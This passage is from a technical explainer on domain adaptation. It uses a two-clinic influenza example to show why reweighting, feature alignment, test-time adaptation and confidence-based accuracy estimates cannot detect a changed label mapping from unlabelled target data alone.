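| Source patients | Range of reweighted estimates | True error in the changed target |
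|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9% to 25% | 52% |
| 10,000 | 16.2% to 17.8% | 52% |
| 1,000,000 | 16.9% to 17.1% | 52% |

The estimate converges on the error that the rule would have if the mapping had stayed the same. Its distance from the true error is

Σ_x P_T(x) × [P_T(h is wrong | x) − P_S(h is wrong | x)]

which is 0.7 × (0.7 − 0.2) = 0.35 for the two clinics, since nothing changed for patients without the symptoms. The number of source patients does not appear in this expression. A bigger sample does make the confidence interval look more convincing, though, and someone who knew only the width of the interval might trust the estimate from a million patients most.

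### Weights that use target labels

Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, keep the factor P_T(y|x) / P_S(y|x), which covariate-shift methods drop. They assume that a large labelled source sample and a much smaller labelled target sample are available, and they estimate the full ratio P_T(x,y) / P_S(x,y) from both.

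Suppose the target clinic confirms the diagnoses of 100 patients. A typical sample would have 21 patients with the symptoms and influenza, 49 with only the symptoms, 3 with only influenza and 27 with neither. Dividing these counts by the source counts gives the full weights in the earlier table. With these weights, the source patients with fever and cough count as 21 with influenza and 49 without it. A model retrained on the weighted data never diagnoses influenza, which is the best rule for the changed target.

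All the information about the new mapping comes from those 100 patients. Without their diagnoses, the only new information would be that 70% of patients have fever and cough, and the weights would again be 1.4 and 0.6. The small sample also limits the precision of the correction. With 70 labelled patients who have the symptoms, the estimated share with influenza has a standard error of about 5.5 percentage points, however many source patients there are.

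The source data are unnecessary in such a simple example, because the 100 target patients are enough to find the best rule. They become useful when there are many features and too few target labels to learn from alone. Fang and colleagues illustrate this with artificial data spread over a grid of four squares. The source covers only the two left squares, and each of the four squares contains one labelled target point. Training on the four target points alone gave unsatisfactory boundaries between the labels, while their method, which also used the source data, did well.

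With images, nobody can count how often each combination of features and label occurs, so estimating the weights requires comparing cases through a learned representation. This is circular, because that representation comes from a good classifier, and training a good classifier requires the weights. Dynamic importance weighting, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, estimates weights from the current network's losses or internal features, trains the network a little further, and repeats.

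Even perfect full weights fail when the target contains combinations of features and label that are missing from the source. Suppose that all source patients with fever and cough had influenza, and no target patients with those symptoms did. The source would have no patients with the symptoms but without influenza to count more heavily, and those with both would get a weight of zero. If patients without the symptoms were the same in the source and target, the reweighted estimate of the old rule's error would be 3%, when the true error would be 73%. Changed facts, such as the new SOFA rules, often create combinations that are missing from the source.

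Fang and colleagues prove that the reweighted loss is always too low in such cases if the loss is positive for every prediction. Their solution, generalised importance weighting, splits the target support (the combinations of features and label that occur in the target) into a part that the source also covers and a part that it doesn't. They make the split with a one-class support vector machine, which learns which region a set of examples occupies. They then use the labelled target cases in the shared part to estimate weights for the source, and add the other labelled target cases directly to the training data. In the extreme example, the model would learn the new mapping for patients with fever and cough entirely from target labels.

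### Matching features instead of weighting patients

Feature alignment transforms the features instead of reweighting the examples. Kouw and Loog use the example of predicting heart disease from age and cholesterol, with a hospital in Budapest as the source and one in Long Beach, California, as the target. The Budapest patients are younger on average, so an alignment method might shift their ages upwards until the two groups overlap and then train a classifier on the shifted data. This works if a patient in Budapest has about the same risk as a somewhat older patient in Long Beach with the same cholesterol. But ages and cholesterol levels are not enough to tell whether this is true, and Kouw and Loog point out that matching the features does not imply matching P(Y|X).

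Neural networks can learn much more complicated transformations. In a domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), one part of the network turns each input into a representation Z, and a second part predicts the label from Z. A third part, the discriminator, predicts from Z whether the input came from the source or the target. The network learns a representation from which the second part can predict source labels well but the discriminator can't distinguish source from target.

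The theoretical case for alignment relies mainly on a bound by Ben-David and colleagues (2010). Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, state it with an extra term for finite samples. Without that term, it is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S,T) + λ

Here ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the source and target errors of the classifier h. The divergence d(S,T) compares the two feature distributions. It is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers under consideration, between how often the pair disagrees in the source and how often it disagrees in the target, so it does not depend on labels. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier under consideration can reach.

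The proof takes three steps. Let h* be the classifier with the lowest combined error.

1. In the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree, so ε_T(h) is at most ε_T(h*) plus their rate of disagreement in the target.
2. By the definition of the divergence, their rate of disagreement in the target is at most ½ d(S,T) above that in the source.
3. Wherever they disagree in the source, at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*).

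Adding these up gives the bound, with λ = ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*).

Source labels are enough to estimate the first term, and features from both populations are enough for the second, but the third, λ, depends on target labels. Redko and colleagues list two dozen bounds on the target error, and about two thirds of them contain a term that cannot be estimated from source labels and features alone. An algorithm that minimises only the first two terms relies on λ being small. But λ depends on the representation, so changing the representation to reduce the divergence also changes λ.

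Suppose, in the two-clinic example, that an alignment method codes 20 of the 70 target patients with fever and cough as having no symptoms, and chooses them without regard to whether they have influenza. Then 50% of patients in each clinic are coded as having the symptoms, so the representations match perfectly. The table gives the terms of the bound for the rule "diagnose influenza if the code says fever with cough".

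| | Unchanged mapping, before alignment | Unchanged mapping, after | Changed mapping, before | Changed mapping, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source error | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Half the divergence | 20% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Lowest joint error, λ | 32% | 44% | 67% | 59% |
| Bound on target error | 67% | 59% | 102% | 74% |
| Actual target error | 17% | 29% | 52% | 44% |

The first two rows are the same whether or not the mapping has changed, because the source labels and the unlabelled target data are the same. An alignment method would therefore do the same thing in both cases. When the mapping is unchanged, alignment raises the target error from 17% to 29% and λ from 32% to 44%, although the bound as a whole falls. When the mapping has changed, the error happens to fall, because the model diagnoses influenza less often in a clinic where it has become rare, but the error is still far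 above the best rule's 24%. The bound is also very loose. Before alignment, it is 102% in the changed clinic, which doesn't rule out any error rate.

### A perfect match with the wrong mapping

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, constructed an example in which alignment raises λ from its lowest possible value and ends in total failure. The only feature is a number x. In the source, x lies between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 if x is above −1/2. In the target, x lies between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 if x is below 3/2. All values in each range are equally likely. Predicting 1 whenever x is between −1/2 and 3/2 is correct for every case in both populations, so λ is 0 before alignment.

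Now suppose the representation adds 1 to every source value and subtracts 1 from every target value. Both populations are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, and no discriminator can tell them apart better than chance. But the label is 1 in the upper half of that range for the source and in the lower half for the target. Whatever a classifier predicts for a given value is right in one population and wrong in the other, so its two error rates add up to 1, and a classifier with no source error gets every target case wrong.

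Before the transformation, this example had no concept shift, because no value of x occurred in both populations. Alignment mapped source and target cases with opposite labels to the same values, which created the most severe concept shift possible.

The same populations can be aligned in more than one way. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) gives an example in which the source cases fill the upper-left and lower-right quarters of a square, and the target cases fill the other two. Horizontal and vertical position each have the same distribution in both populations, so either one is a perfectly aligned representation. Suppose the label is 1 in the top half of the square and 0 in the bottom half. In the source, the top half contains only cases on the left and the bottom half only cases on the right, so a classifier can predict the label perfectly from either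 position. In the target, the rule learned from vertical position is still always right, but the rule learned from horizontal position is always wrong. Both have zero source error and zero divergence, so an algorithm that minimises only those two quantities may choose either. The paper compares domain adaptation to causal inference because success in both often depends entirely on appropriate assumptions about things nobody can observe.

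Zhao and colleagues also proved an upper bound that replaces λ with a direct measure of how far apart the mappings are:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + d′(S,T) + min{E_S|f_S(x) − f_T(x)|, E_T|f_S(x) − f_T(x)|}

Here f_S(x) and f_T(x) are the probabilities that the label is 1 in the source and in the target, and E_S and E_T are averages over source and target cases. The divergence d′ is closely related to the earlier one. For the two clinics before alignment, d′ is 20%, and the mappings differ by 50 percentage points for half of the source patients, so the bound is 15% + 20% + 25% = 60%. This is much closer to the true 52% than 102% is. But calculating the last term requires target labels, as calculating λ did, and the term has the problem with unmatched supports described earlier. Chen and Xia's own measure of the difference between mappings avoids the support problem, but they estimate it using labelled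 samples from both populations.

### Alignment when the label frequencies differ

There is a simpler reason to expect trouble whenever a label is more common in one population than in the other, even if the counterexample is too contrived to matter in practice.

If the representation has the same distribution in source and target, so do the predictions made from it. A model that diagnoses influenza in 50% of source patients will then diagnose it in 50% of target patients. Only 24% of patients in the changed clinic have influenza, so the model must misdiagnose at least 26% of patients there. More generally, with two labels and perfect alignment, the source and target error rates must sum to at least the difference in label frequency, which is 45% − 24% = 21 percentage points for these clinics.

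Zhao and colleagues proved a version of this that also covers imperfect alignment. It uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, written d_JS, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap:

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ [d_JS(labels in S, labels in T) − d_JS(representations in S, representations in T)]²

If label frequencies differ between source and target, making the representations more alike raises the lowest possible joint error. Using separate transformations for source and target does not prevent this increase. This bound on the error applies when the label frequencies differ by at least as much as the representations.

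The general bound is weak, though. With perfect alignment, its minimum for the sum of the two clinics' errors is only 1.8%, compared with 21% from simple counting. As Zhao and colleagues point out, the bound is also uninformative for their own counterexample, where half the labels are 1 in both populations and the joint error is 100%. A changed mapping can therefore make alignment fail completely even when the label frequencies stay the same.

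Aligned features can also have a different mapping when the original features caused no such difficulty. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Conditional and Label Shift*, prove this for label shift, where P(X|Y) stays the same. The core of the argument fits on one line. For any representation z,

P(y) = Σ_z P(y|z) P(z)

If P(z) and P(y|z) were both the same in source and target, P(y) would be the same too. Under label shift P(y) differs, so perfectly aligning P(z) forces P(y|z) to differ, which creates concept shift in the features the classifier receives.

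With two labels, the result is even worse. Let P(z|y=1) and P(z|y=0) be the distributions of the representation for patients with and without influenza. Under label shift they are the same in both clinics if the same transformation applies to everyone, and therefore

P_S(z) − P_T(z) = [P_S(y=1) − P_T(y=1)] × [P(z|y=1) − P(z|y=0)]

The first bracket on the right is not zero, so the left side can be zero only if the second bracket is. The representation must then look the same for patients with and without influenza, which makes it useless for diagnosis. In the earlier example of label shift, where influenza fell from 45% of patients to about 17%, every patient's chance of influenza given the aligned representation would be 45% in the source and about 17% in the target.

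Label shift alone can be corrected without alignment if it is known to be label shift. Liu and colleagues' method alternates between estimating the target's label frequencies and aligning the features within each label. They assume that the mapping from learned features to labels does not otherwise change. They regard concept shift, such as different countries classing a tomato as a fruit or a vegetable, as uncommon in the standard image tasks they study.

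### Does alignment fail in practice?

Zhao and colleagues trained a DANN to recognise handwritten and photographed digits, using three datasets (MNIST, USPS and SVHN) whose digit frequencies differ. In four combinations of source and target, accuracy on the target rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually declined, while accuracy on the source kept improving. This fits their theory, and they saw the same pattern with artificially unbalanced data. The results don't prove that different label frequencies caused the decline, since a network that fits the source more closely might also get worse on the target for other reasons. The experiment also doesn't test concept shift in the original images, because a picture of a seven is labelled as a seven in all three datasets.

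*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls algorithms that align features and minimise source error "fundamentally flawed" when label frequencies differ. This is fair as a statement about guarantees, but such algorithms sometimes help in practice. When Chen and Xia tested two alignment methods, CORAL and MMD, on handwritten digits whose colours shift between domains, both had lower error than ordinary training. They followed the DomainBed benchmark, in which these methods align several labelled training domains with one another. Differences between labelled domains can reveal that a feature such as colour is unreliable, which a single source and an unlabelled target cannot do. The result is therefore encouraging for people with several labelled sources, but it gives the second clinic little reason to expect the same improvement.

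### Adapting to unlabelled cases during use

Test-time adaptation updates a model while it is in use, based on incoming unlabelled cases. *A probabilistic framework for online test-time adaptation* (2026) gives disease-monitoring models in different hospitals as one application, so the method might seem to suit the second clinic. According to the paper, the vast majority of work in the area relies on minimising entropy, a measure of how uncertain a prediction is. For two labels, entropy is highest at a probability of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%, so minimising it makes the model more confident.

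*Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) describes the assumption behind this as confident predictions being better. *WISE-ATTA* (2026) traces it to the observation that many shifts mainly reduce a model's confidence without changing the predicted class. For example, a model may be less confident about a blurred photograph of a dog but still correctly predict "dog". In the changed clinic, the model is as confident as before, but its predictions for patients with fever and cough are usually wrong.

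*Multi-Label Test-Time Adaptation with Bound Entropy Minimization* (2025) proves that entropy minimisation raises the probability of the most confident class and lowers the total probability of the rest. For two labels, this follows from a short calculation. Let p be the predicted probability of influenza and a = ln(p/(1−p)) the logarithm of its odds. The entropy H then changes with a at the rate

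dH/da = −a p (1−p)

If p is above one half, a is positive and reducing the entropy increases it further. If p is below one half, reducing the entropy decreases a. So if the model can adjust its prediction for each group of patients separately, a prediction of 80% moves towards 100% and one of 10% moves towards 0%. The rule stays the same, and the model ends up assigning nearly 100% probability to a diagnosis that is wrong for 70% of the patients who receive it.

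Many models cannot adjust each group separately. Suppose this one can only add the same number to everyone's log-odds. At the start, the average rate at which entropy falls as that number rises is

0.7 × 1.386 × 0.16 − 0.3 × 2.197 × 0.09 ≈ 0.10

The result is positive because patients with fever and cough are the majority and outweigh the others. The rate also stays positive as the number grows, so if adaptation continues long enough, the model diagnoses influenza in everyone. Its error then rises from 52% to 76% in the changed clinic, and from 17% to 41% in the unchanged one.

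Practical methods guard against this. According to *WISE-ATTA*, most of them adapt only to cases with low entropy, where the model is confident. In the two clinics, the model is 80% sure about patients with fever and cough and 90% sure about the rest, so a strict enough threshold would exclude everyone with the symptoms. Adaptation would then not reinforce the old diagnosis, but it would not correct the diagnosis either.

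*Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* names pseudo-labels as the other main approach. The model labels the new cases itself and then learns from those labels. In the changed clinic, it would label all 70 patients with fever and cough as having influenza and the other 30 as not having it. The old rule matches all 100 of these labels, although it is wrong about 52 of the patients. Some methods make pseudo-labels more reliable by combining predictions for several altered versions of the same input, which can remove errors caused by noise, but here the predictions for a patient with fever and cough would all be influenza.

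This section's argument against test-time adaptation is based on how the methods work, not on an experiment with a changed mapping. A direct experiment would take cases whose labels had changed and compare a model's errors on them before and after adaptation.

*WISE-ATTA* deals with a variant in which the model can select a limited number of cases to be given true labels as they come in. If it selected the patients whose predictions were least confident, it would begin with those who have fever and cough, and their diagnoses would soon contradict the old mapping. This is partly luck, because the model happened to be less confident about the group whose mapping changed. If it had assigned a 99% probability to influenza for patients with fever and cough, it would have selected the other patients first, and their diagnoses would have matched the old mapping.

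## Why unlabelled target data do not reveal the new mapping

Reweighting, feature alignment and test-time adaptation all fail to correct the old diagnosis in the changed clinic. No method can reliably correct it using only labelled source data and unlabelled target data. The proof compares two possible worlds that produce the same data but require different diagnoses.

### Two worlds, one dataset

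1. Take two worlds, A and B, with the same source distribution P_S(x,y) and the same target features P_T(x). Only the target mapping differs between them.
2. A learner receives n labelled source cases and m unlabelled target cases. The probability of any particular dataset is

   P_S(x₁,y₁) × … × P_S(xₙ,yₙ) × P_T(x′₁) × … × P_T(x′ₘ)

Suppose two worlds, A and B, differ only in the target mapping. The probability of drawing a given set of labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs does not depend on that mapping, so every dataset is equally probable in A and B. A learner turns a dataset into a classifier, perhaps with some randomness, so the classifiers it produces also have the same distribution in both worlds. If no classifier is good in both worlds, the learner does badly in at least one of them.

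The argument holds for any sample size. Even with infinite data, the learner would know P_S(x,y) and P_T(x) exactly, but these are the same in both worlds.

In the extreme case, the features determine the label, and every target label in B is the opposite of the label in A. A classifier h is then right about a case in one world exactly when it is wrong about it in the other, so

R_A(h) + R_B(h) = 1

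The same holds for a learner's average error over all the datasets it might receive. Its average error is therefore 50% or more in at least one of the worlds, which is no better than tossing a coin.

### The calculation for the two clinics

The argument does not need a complete flip. Let A be the target clinic with the unchanged mapping and B the one with the second infection. Patients without fever and cough probably don't have influenza in either world, so the only open question is what to do about the 70% who have the symptoms. The wrong choice has these excess errors:

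Not diagnosing influenza, mapping unchanged: 0.7 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.42

Diagnosing influenza, mapping changed: 0.7 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.28

A learner can also hedge by diagnosing influenza with some probability q. Its excess error is then 0.42 × (1 − q) in A and 0.28 × q in B. The two excess errors are equal when q = 0.6.

| Rule for patients with fever and cough | Excess error, mapping unchanged | Excess error, mapping changed | Worst case |
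|---|---|---|---|
| Always diagnose influenza | 0 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Never diagnose influenza | 0.42 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Diagnose with probability 0.6 | 0.168 | 0.168 | 0.168 |

To see that nothing beats 0.168, take a weighted average of the two excess errors, with weight 0.4 on A and 0.6 on B:

0.4 × 0.42 × (1 − q) + 0.6 × 0.28 × q = 0.168

The q cancels, so the average is 0.168 whatever the learner does with these patients, and the larger of the two numbers must be at least 0.168. Mistakes about the other patients would only raise the average. A learner might choose q after looking at the data, but its average q would still be the same in both worlds, so the same calculation would hold with the average q in place of q.

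Although nobody would want a doctor to diagnose at random, the figure of 0.168 measures how much the data leave undetermined. It is the same for a hundred patients as for a million.

The same argument applies to reweighting. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) shows that two tasks can have indistinguishable training data, yet reweighting greatly improves the result in one and ruins it in the other. Redko and colleagues describe such a pair. In one instance of it, source cases are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 everywhere else. Target cases lie between 0.9 and 1. The model must choose a cutoff and predict 1 below it and 0 above it.

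Without weights, the best cutoff for the source is 0.7, which means predicting 0 for every target case. Reweighting discards all source cases below 0.9, and the rest have label 1, so the cutoff moves up to 1 and the model predicts 1 for every target case. If the target labels are 1, as in the source, reweighting cuts the target error from 100% to zero. If they are 0, it raises the error from zero to 100%. (The survey prints the second task's target label as 1, but the error rates it reports fit only a label of 0.)

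### Finding out how wrong the model is

Measuring an old model's accuracy in the target is, in general, no easier than finding a better model, as Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Without further assumptions, target accuracy is identifiable if and only if P_S(x,y) and P_T(x) fix a unique target mapping (Proposition 1).

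Anyone who knows the target mapping and P_T(x) can calculate the error of any classifier, which proves one direction. For the other direction, if two different target mappings, A and B, are both compatible with the data, we can build a classifier that predicts 0 wherever label 1 is more probable under A than under B, and 1 wherever it is less probable. Wherever the mappings differ, this classifier is more likely to be wrong under A, so its overall error is strictly higher under A. The data do not determine which of the two errors is the real one. In the two-clinic example, this classifier never diagnoses influenza, and its error is 59% if the mapping is unchanged and 24% if it has changed.

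The proposition concerns estimating the accuracy of any classifier, but a particular classifier can have the same accuracy under two different mappings. If influenza rose from 80% to 90% among target patients with fever and cough, and from 10% to 33% among the rest, the old rule's error would stay at 17%. But relying on this would require knowing that the possible changes balance out in this way, and the data do not contain that information either.

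It follows that no estimator of accuracy works for every kind of shift, even if the choice is only between covariate shift and label shift. The clinics illustrate this. Suppose that label shift is responsible for the rise in fever and cough from 50% to 70% of patients. The symptoms occur in 8/9 of patients with influenza and 2/11 of those without, so the new share of patients with influenza, s, must satisfy

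(8/9) × s + (2/11) × (1 − s) = 0.7

which gives s = 73%. The table sets the result beside the two familiar versions of the target clinic. All three rows fit the source data and the unlabelled target data perfectly.

| Assumption | Influenza among those with the symptoms | Influenza among those without | Error of the old rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 80% | 10% | 17% |
| Label shift | 93% | 27% | 13% |
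| A second infection | 30% | 10% | 52% |

Garg and colleagues make the same point with a feature that follows one bell curve for each label. They claim that covariate shift and label shift imply different errors for every classifier, which is slightly too strong. The errors of "always predict 1" and "always predict 0" sum to 1 under either assumption. So if covariate shift implies a higher error than label shift for one of them, it implies a lower error for the other, and some classifiers in between will have the same error under both. Their conclusion still holds, because an estimator has to work for the other classifiers too.

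### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Garg and colleagues nevertheless propose an estimator, average thresholded confidence (ATC), and it does well in their experiments. It works in three steps:

1. Give each case a score for how confident the model is, such as the probability of its preferred label.
2. On held-out source data, find the threshold for which the share of cases below it equals the model's error rate.
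3. Report the share of target cases below that threshold as the estimated target error.

For example, if a model is wrong about 10% of source cases, ATC sets the threshold so that 10% of source cases fall below it. If 25% of target cases fall below the same threshold, the estimated target accuracy is 75%. The model will have got some cases below the threshold right and some above it wrong. These two groups are equal in size in the source because of how the threshold is set, and the estimate is accurate if they are also equal in size in the target.

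The researchers tested ATC on images, satellite photographs, product reviews and online comments, using target labels only to check the estimates. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, ATC's estimates for naturally shifted data were off by 0.8 percentage points on average, compared with about 6 for the other methods. These figures are for a model whose confidence the researchers had first adjusted to match its accuracy on the source. ATC did much worse when the target contained new subgroups of the familiar classes, for example when a model trained to recognise dogs from some breeds is tested on others. In the hardest of these tests, its estimates were off by 18 points, while the other methods were off by 29 or more.

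Most of these shifts make the input harder to recognise without changing its correct label. A model tends to be less confident about such inputs and more often wrong, so its confidence can be used to estimate its accuracy. The good results are therefore evidence that this works for blurred, redrawn or newly collected pictures, but they are little evidence that it works in a clinic where the same symptoms have a different cause.

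Garg and colleagues also prove that ATC works in a simple artificial setting where the mapping again stays the same. One feature fully determines the label, and a second usually agrees with it. The model relies on both, so it makes mistakes when the second feature disagrees with the first. The target differs from the source only in how often the features disagree. When they agree, the model is always correct and has high confidence. The right threshold depends only on the cases where they disagree, so it stays the same however common those cases are. Even in this setting, ATC can overestimate accuracy if the range of the first feature shrinks in the target.

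A change in the mapping alone does not affect ATC's estimate, because ATC uses only the model, the source data and the target features, none of which depends on the target mapping. If the target clinic had the same 50% of patients with fever and cough as the source, ATC would by construction estimate the old rule's error at the source's 15%. If only 30% of the target patients with fever and cough had influenza, the true error would be 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 40%.

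In the actual target clinic, 70% of patients have the symptoms. The model's confidence has only two values, 80% for patients with fever and cough and 90% for the others, so no threshold puts exactly 15% of source patients below it. Suppose ATC breaks ties at random and counts 30% of the patients with symptoms as below the threshold. This puts 0.5 × 0.3 = 15% of source patients and 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of target patients below it. The table compares ATC's estimate with those from the four other methods in the experiments.

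| Method | How it estimates the target error | Estimate for the old rule |
|---|---|---|
| ATC | Share of target cases below the threshold | 21% |
| Average confidence | 100% minus the model's average confidence | 17% |
| Difference of confidences | Source error plus the fall in average confidence | 17% |
| Reweighting | Source error, weighted by confidence level | 17% |
| Disagreement | How often two separately trained models disagree | 0% |

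The last estimate is zero because two models trained on plenty of data from the first clinic would both learn the old rule and never disagree. The true error is 17% if the mapping is unchanged and 52% if it has changed, but each of the five estimates is the same in both cases. Any new estimator with the same inputs would also give the same estimate in both cases, however well it did on blurred photographs.

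### Limits that remain when the mapping is unchanged

Several well-known impossibility theorems sound like the two-worlds argument but concern a different problem. They hold even if P(Y|X) has not changed.

Ben David and colleagues study three assumptions: the source and target features are similar, some classifier under consideration has a low error in both populations, and the mapping is unchanged. If the first two hold, the joint-error bound from the previous section guarantees a low target error. Ben David and colleagues prove that if either of the first two is dropped, no algorithm can guarantee a low target error without target labels, even when the other two assumptions hold. In Redko and colleagues' statement of the theorems, one can choose a source distribution and a set of target features such that, for any algorithm and any sample sizes, some labelling of the target gives the algorithm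 an error of at least 50% with a probability of at least 50%.

The target labels can still vary when the mapping is unchanged and the source distribution is fixed, because an unchanged mapping does not constrain the labels of feature values that never occur in the source. Redko and colleagues give an example in which source and target cases alternate along a line. For instance, the source cases could lie at 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and so on, all with label 0, and the target cases at 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and so on, all with label 1. No value occurs in both populations, so there is no shared value for which the mapping could have changed. A model that can only choose a cutoff can barely distinguish the two sets of features, and a cutoff that is right for all source cases is wrong for nearly all target cases.

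By contrast, both clinics see patients with and without the symptoms, so an unchanged mapping would determine every diagnosis. The only difficulty is not knowing whether the mapping has changed.

Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, ask how much data a learner needs when the circumstances are very favourable. In one of their theorems, as Redko and colleagues report it, the mapping is unchanged, and any group of cases is at least half as common in the source as in the target. The learner even knows that all target cases have the same label, so a single target label would solve the problem. Yet without one, no algorithm can guarantee an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ (where ε + δ is below one half) if the source and target samples together contain fewer than

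√((1 − 2(ε + δ)) × |X|)

cases, where |X| is the number of possible feature values.

An example shows where the square root comes from. Suppose source cases are spread evenly over a million feature values, half with label 1 and half with label 0 in no recognisable pattern, and all target cases come from one of the halves. To find out which half, the learner needs a target case with the same features as a source case, whose label it knows. Such matches start to appear when the samples reach roughly the square root of the number of possible values, just as two people in a group of 23 probably share a birthday. With ε and δ both at 0.1, the theorem requires at least 775 cases for a million values. For 50 yes-or-no features, which have about 10¹⁵ possible combinations, it requires 26 million.

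The problem remains even if we assume that similar cases have similar labels. If there are d features, each between 0 and 1, and the label cannot change faster than a rate λ, the number of possible values in the formula becomes (λ + 1)^d. For 20 features and λ = 3, the minimum is still about 812,000 cases.

Unlike the two-worlds argument, these results leave a use for unlabelled target data. Ben-David and Urner also describe settings in which a large enough sample suffices, even if most of it is unlabelled target cases. As Redko and colleagues describe it, one method divides the feature space into small boxes, discards source cases from boxes that contain no target cases, and trains on the rest. The number of source labels it needs then depends on how flexible the classifiers are and how well the source covers the target, and no longer on the number of possible feature values.

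In an example from the same survey, three points on a line have labels 1, 0 and 1, and a model may cut the line only once, so no cut classifies all three correctly. If the target contains only the middle point and one of the ends, a single cut is enough, and a learner can use unlabelled target data to find out which end it is. Without those data, even unlimited source data cannot determine which cut to use. A learner can therefore use target features to identify which cases matter, as long as the source labels are correct for those cases.

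### Averaging over possible worlds

A worst-case theorem can be too pessimistic if the worst case is rare. *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Dong, Liu and Mao, 2025) therefore averages over possible problems. In its model, a source distribution, a target distribution and a labelling rule are drawn from a known probability distribution. Source and target share the same rule, so the mapping is again unchanged. The best learner computes the probability of each rule given the data and predicts, for each target case, the label with the highest total probability across the rules.

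In one of their examples, a cutoff lies somewhere between −1 and 1, with every position equally likely, and target cases are spread evenly over the same range. If all source cases lie outside this range, their labels give no information about the cutoff, and the best learner misclassifies 25% of target cases on average. If the source cases also cover the outer half of the range, from −1 to −½ and from ½ to 1, its average error falls to about 6%.

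For harder problems, Dong and colleagues bound the error by the remaining uncertainty about target labels. Let U be the average entropy, in bits, of a target label given everything the learner knows, and let e* be the error of the best learner. With two labels, every learner's error is at least

U²/4 + (e*)²

If the less likely label of a case has probability r, the entropy of the label is at most 2√(r(1 − r)). The average of r over the target is e*, so squaring and averaging gives U² ≤ 4(e* − (e*)²), and rearranging this proves the bound.

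Dong and colleagues assume an unchanged mapping, but this algebra depends only on how uncertain the target labels are, whatever the cause. Suppose that either all target patients with fever and cough have influenza or none do, that both are equally likely, and that the other patients' diagnoses are certain. Then U is 0.7 bits, since 70% of patients have a label as uncertain as a coin toss. The best learner is wrong about 35% of patients on average, so the bound of 24.5% is valid but rather loose. No amount of unlabelled data would reduce U here, whereas a better source sample did reduce it in the cutoff example.

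### Nature does not flip labels at random

The obvious objection to the two-worlds argument is that one of the worlds may be far-fetched. A disease usually has the same symptoms in different clinics, and a model that works in one hospital often works reasonably well in another.

An old model can still be worth using when the mapping is unlikely to have changed. Let p be the probability that it has changed as in the two-clinic example. Keeping the old rule has an expected excess error of 0.28 × p, and never diagnosing influenza has one of 0.42 × (1 − p), so the old rule is better when p is below 60%. If p is 5%, the old rule's expected excess error is only 1.4 percentage points.

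But the 5% has to come from outside the unlabelled data. Every unlabelled dataset is equally probable in both worlds, so by Bayes' rule the data leave the odds unchanged. Even after seeing a million unlabelled patients, someone who started at 5% should keep the old rule, and someone who started at 80% should drop it. The average-case approach also needs a prior, and Dong and colleagues assume that the learner is given the distribution over possible worlds.

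The objection is also stronger in some settings than in others. New virus variants and revised definitions do change mappings, and malware writers deliberately change them for the inputs where relying on the old mapping will do the most harm.

A better version of the objection is that changes in the features and changes in the mapping often go together. A second infection would probably have made fever and cough more common, so the rise from 50% to 70% is itself a clue. Suppose such an infection always raises the share of patients with symptoms to about 70%, and that only one clinic in ten has a share that high otherwise. A 5% prior probability of a changed mapping then becomes

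0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 34%

Here the unlabelled data do matter. In another of Dong and colleagues' examples they determine the mapping completely, because the boundary between the labels is known in advance to always run through the middle of the target cases. Once those cases have been observed, a single source label is enough to identify which label belongs on each side. Alarms that monitor a model's inputs for signs of trouble rely on a similar link between the inputs and the mapping. But target features alone cannot establish that link. The "one clinic in ten" would have to come from earlier outbreaks with confirmed diagnoses, or from knowledge of how infections spread.

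So ruling out the changed clinic is an assumption that, however reasonable, has to come from outside these data. Unlabelled data can refute some assumptions. Under label shift, the share of target patients with fever and cough would have to lie between 18%, if nobody had influenza, and 89%, if everybody did, so a share of 95% would refute label shift. But an unchanged mapping is compatible with any share from 0% to 100%, so unlabelled patients can never refute it.

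## Domain knowledge that can stand in for target labels

An assumption can replace target labels if only one target mapping is consistent with it, the source data and the unlabelled target data. The simplest such assumption is covariate shift, which holds P(Y|X) fixed. In the two-clinic example, the first clinic's 80% still applies under this assumption, and the old rule's error is 17%. Other assumptions hold a different part of the joint distribution fixed, so the new mapping has to be calculated.

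### Recovering the mapping under label shift

Label shift holds P(X|Y) fixed, so the only unknown in the second clinic is the share of patients with influenza, s. With one symptom, a single equation gives s. With X-rays or long medical records, nobody can write down P(X|Y), and Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, use a classifier's predictions in place of the features. A prediction ŷ depends on the true label only through the features. If P(X|Y) is fixed, P(ŷ|Y) must be fixed too, and therefore

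P_T(ŷ) = Σ_y P_S(ŷ|y) P_T(y)

The left side is how often the classifier makes each prediction on target data, which we can count without labels. The probabilities P_S(ŷ|y) form the confusion matrix, which we estimate from held-out labelled source data. This gives one equation per label, enough to solve for the label frequencies P_T(y). More recent estimators, such as the one in *Graph-Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (2025), start from the same equation.

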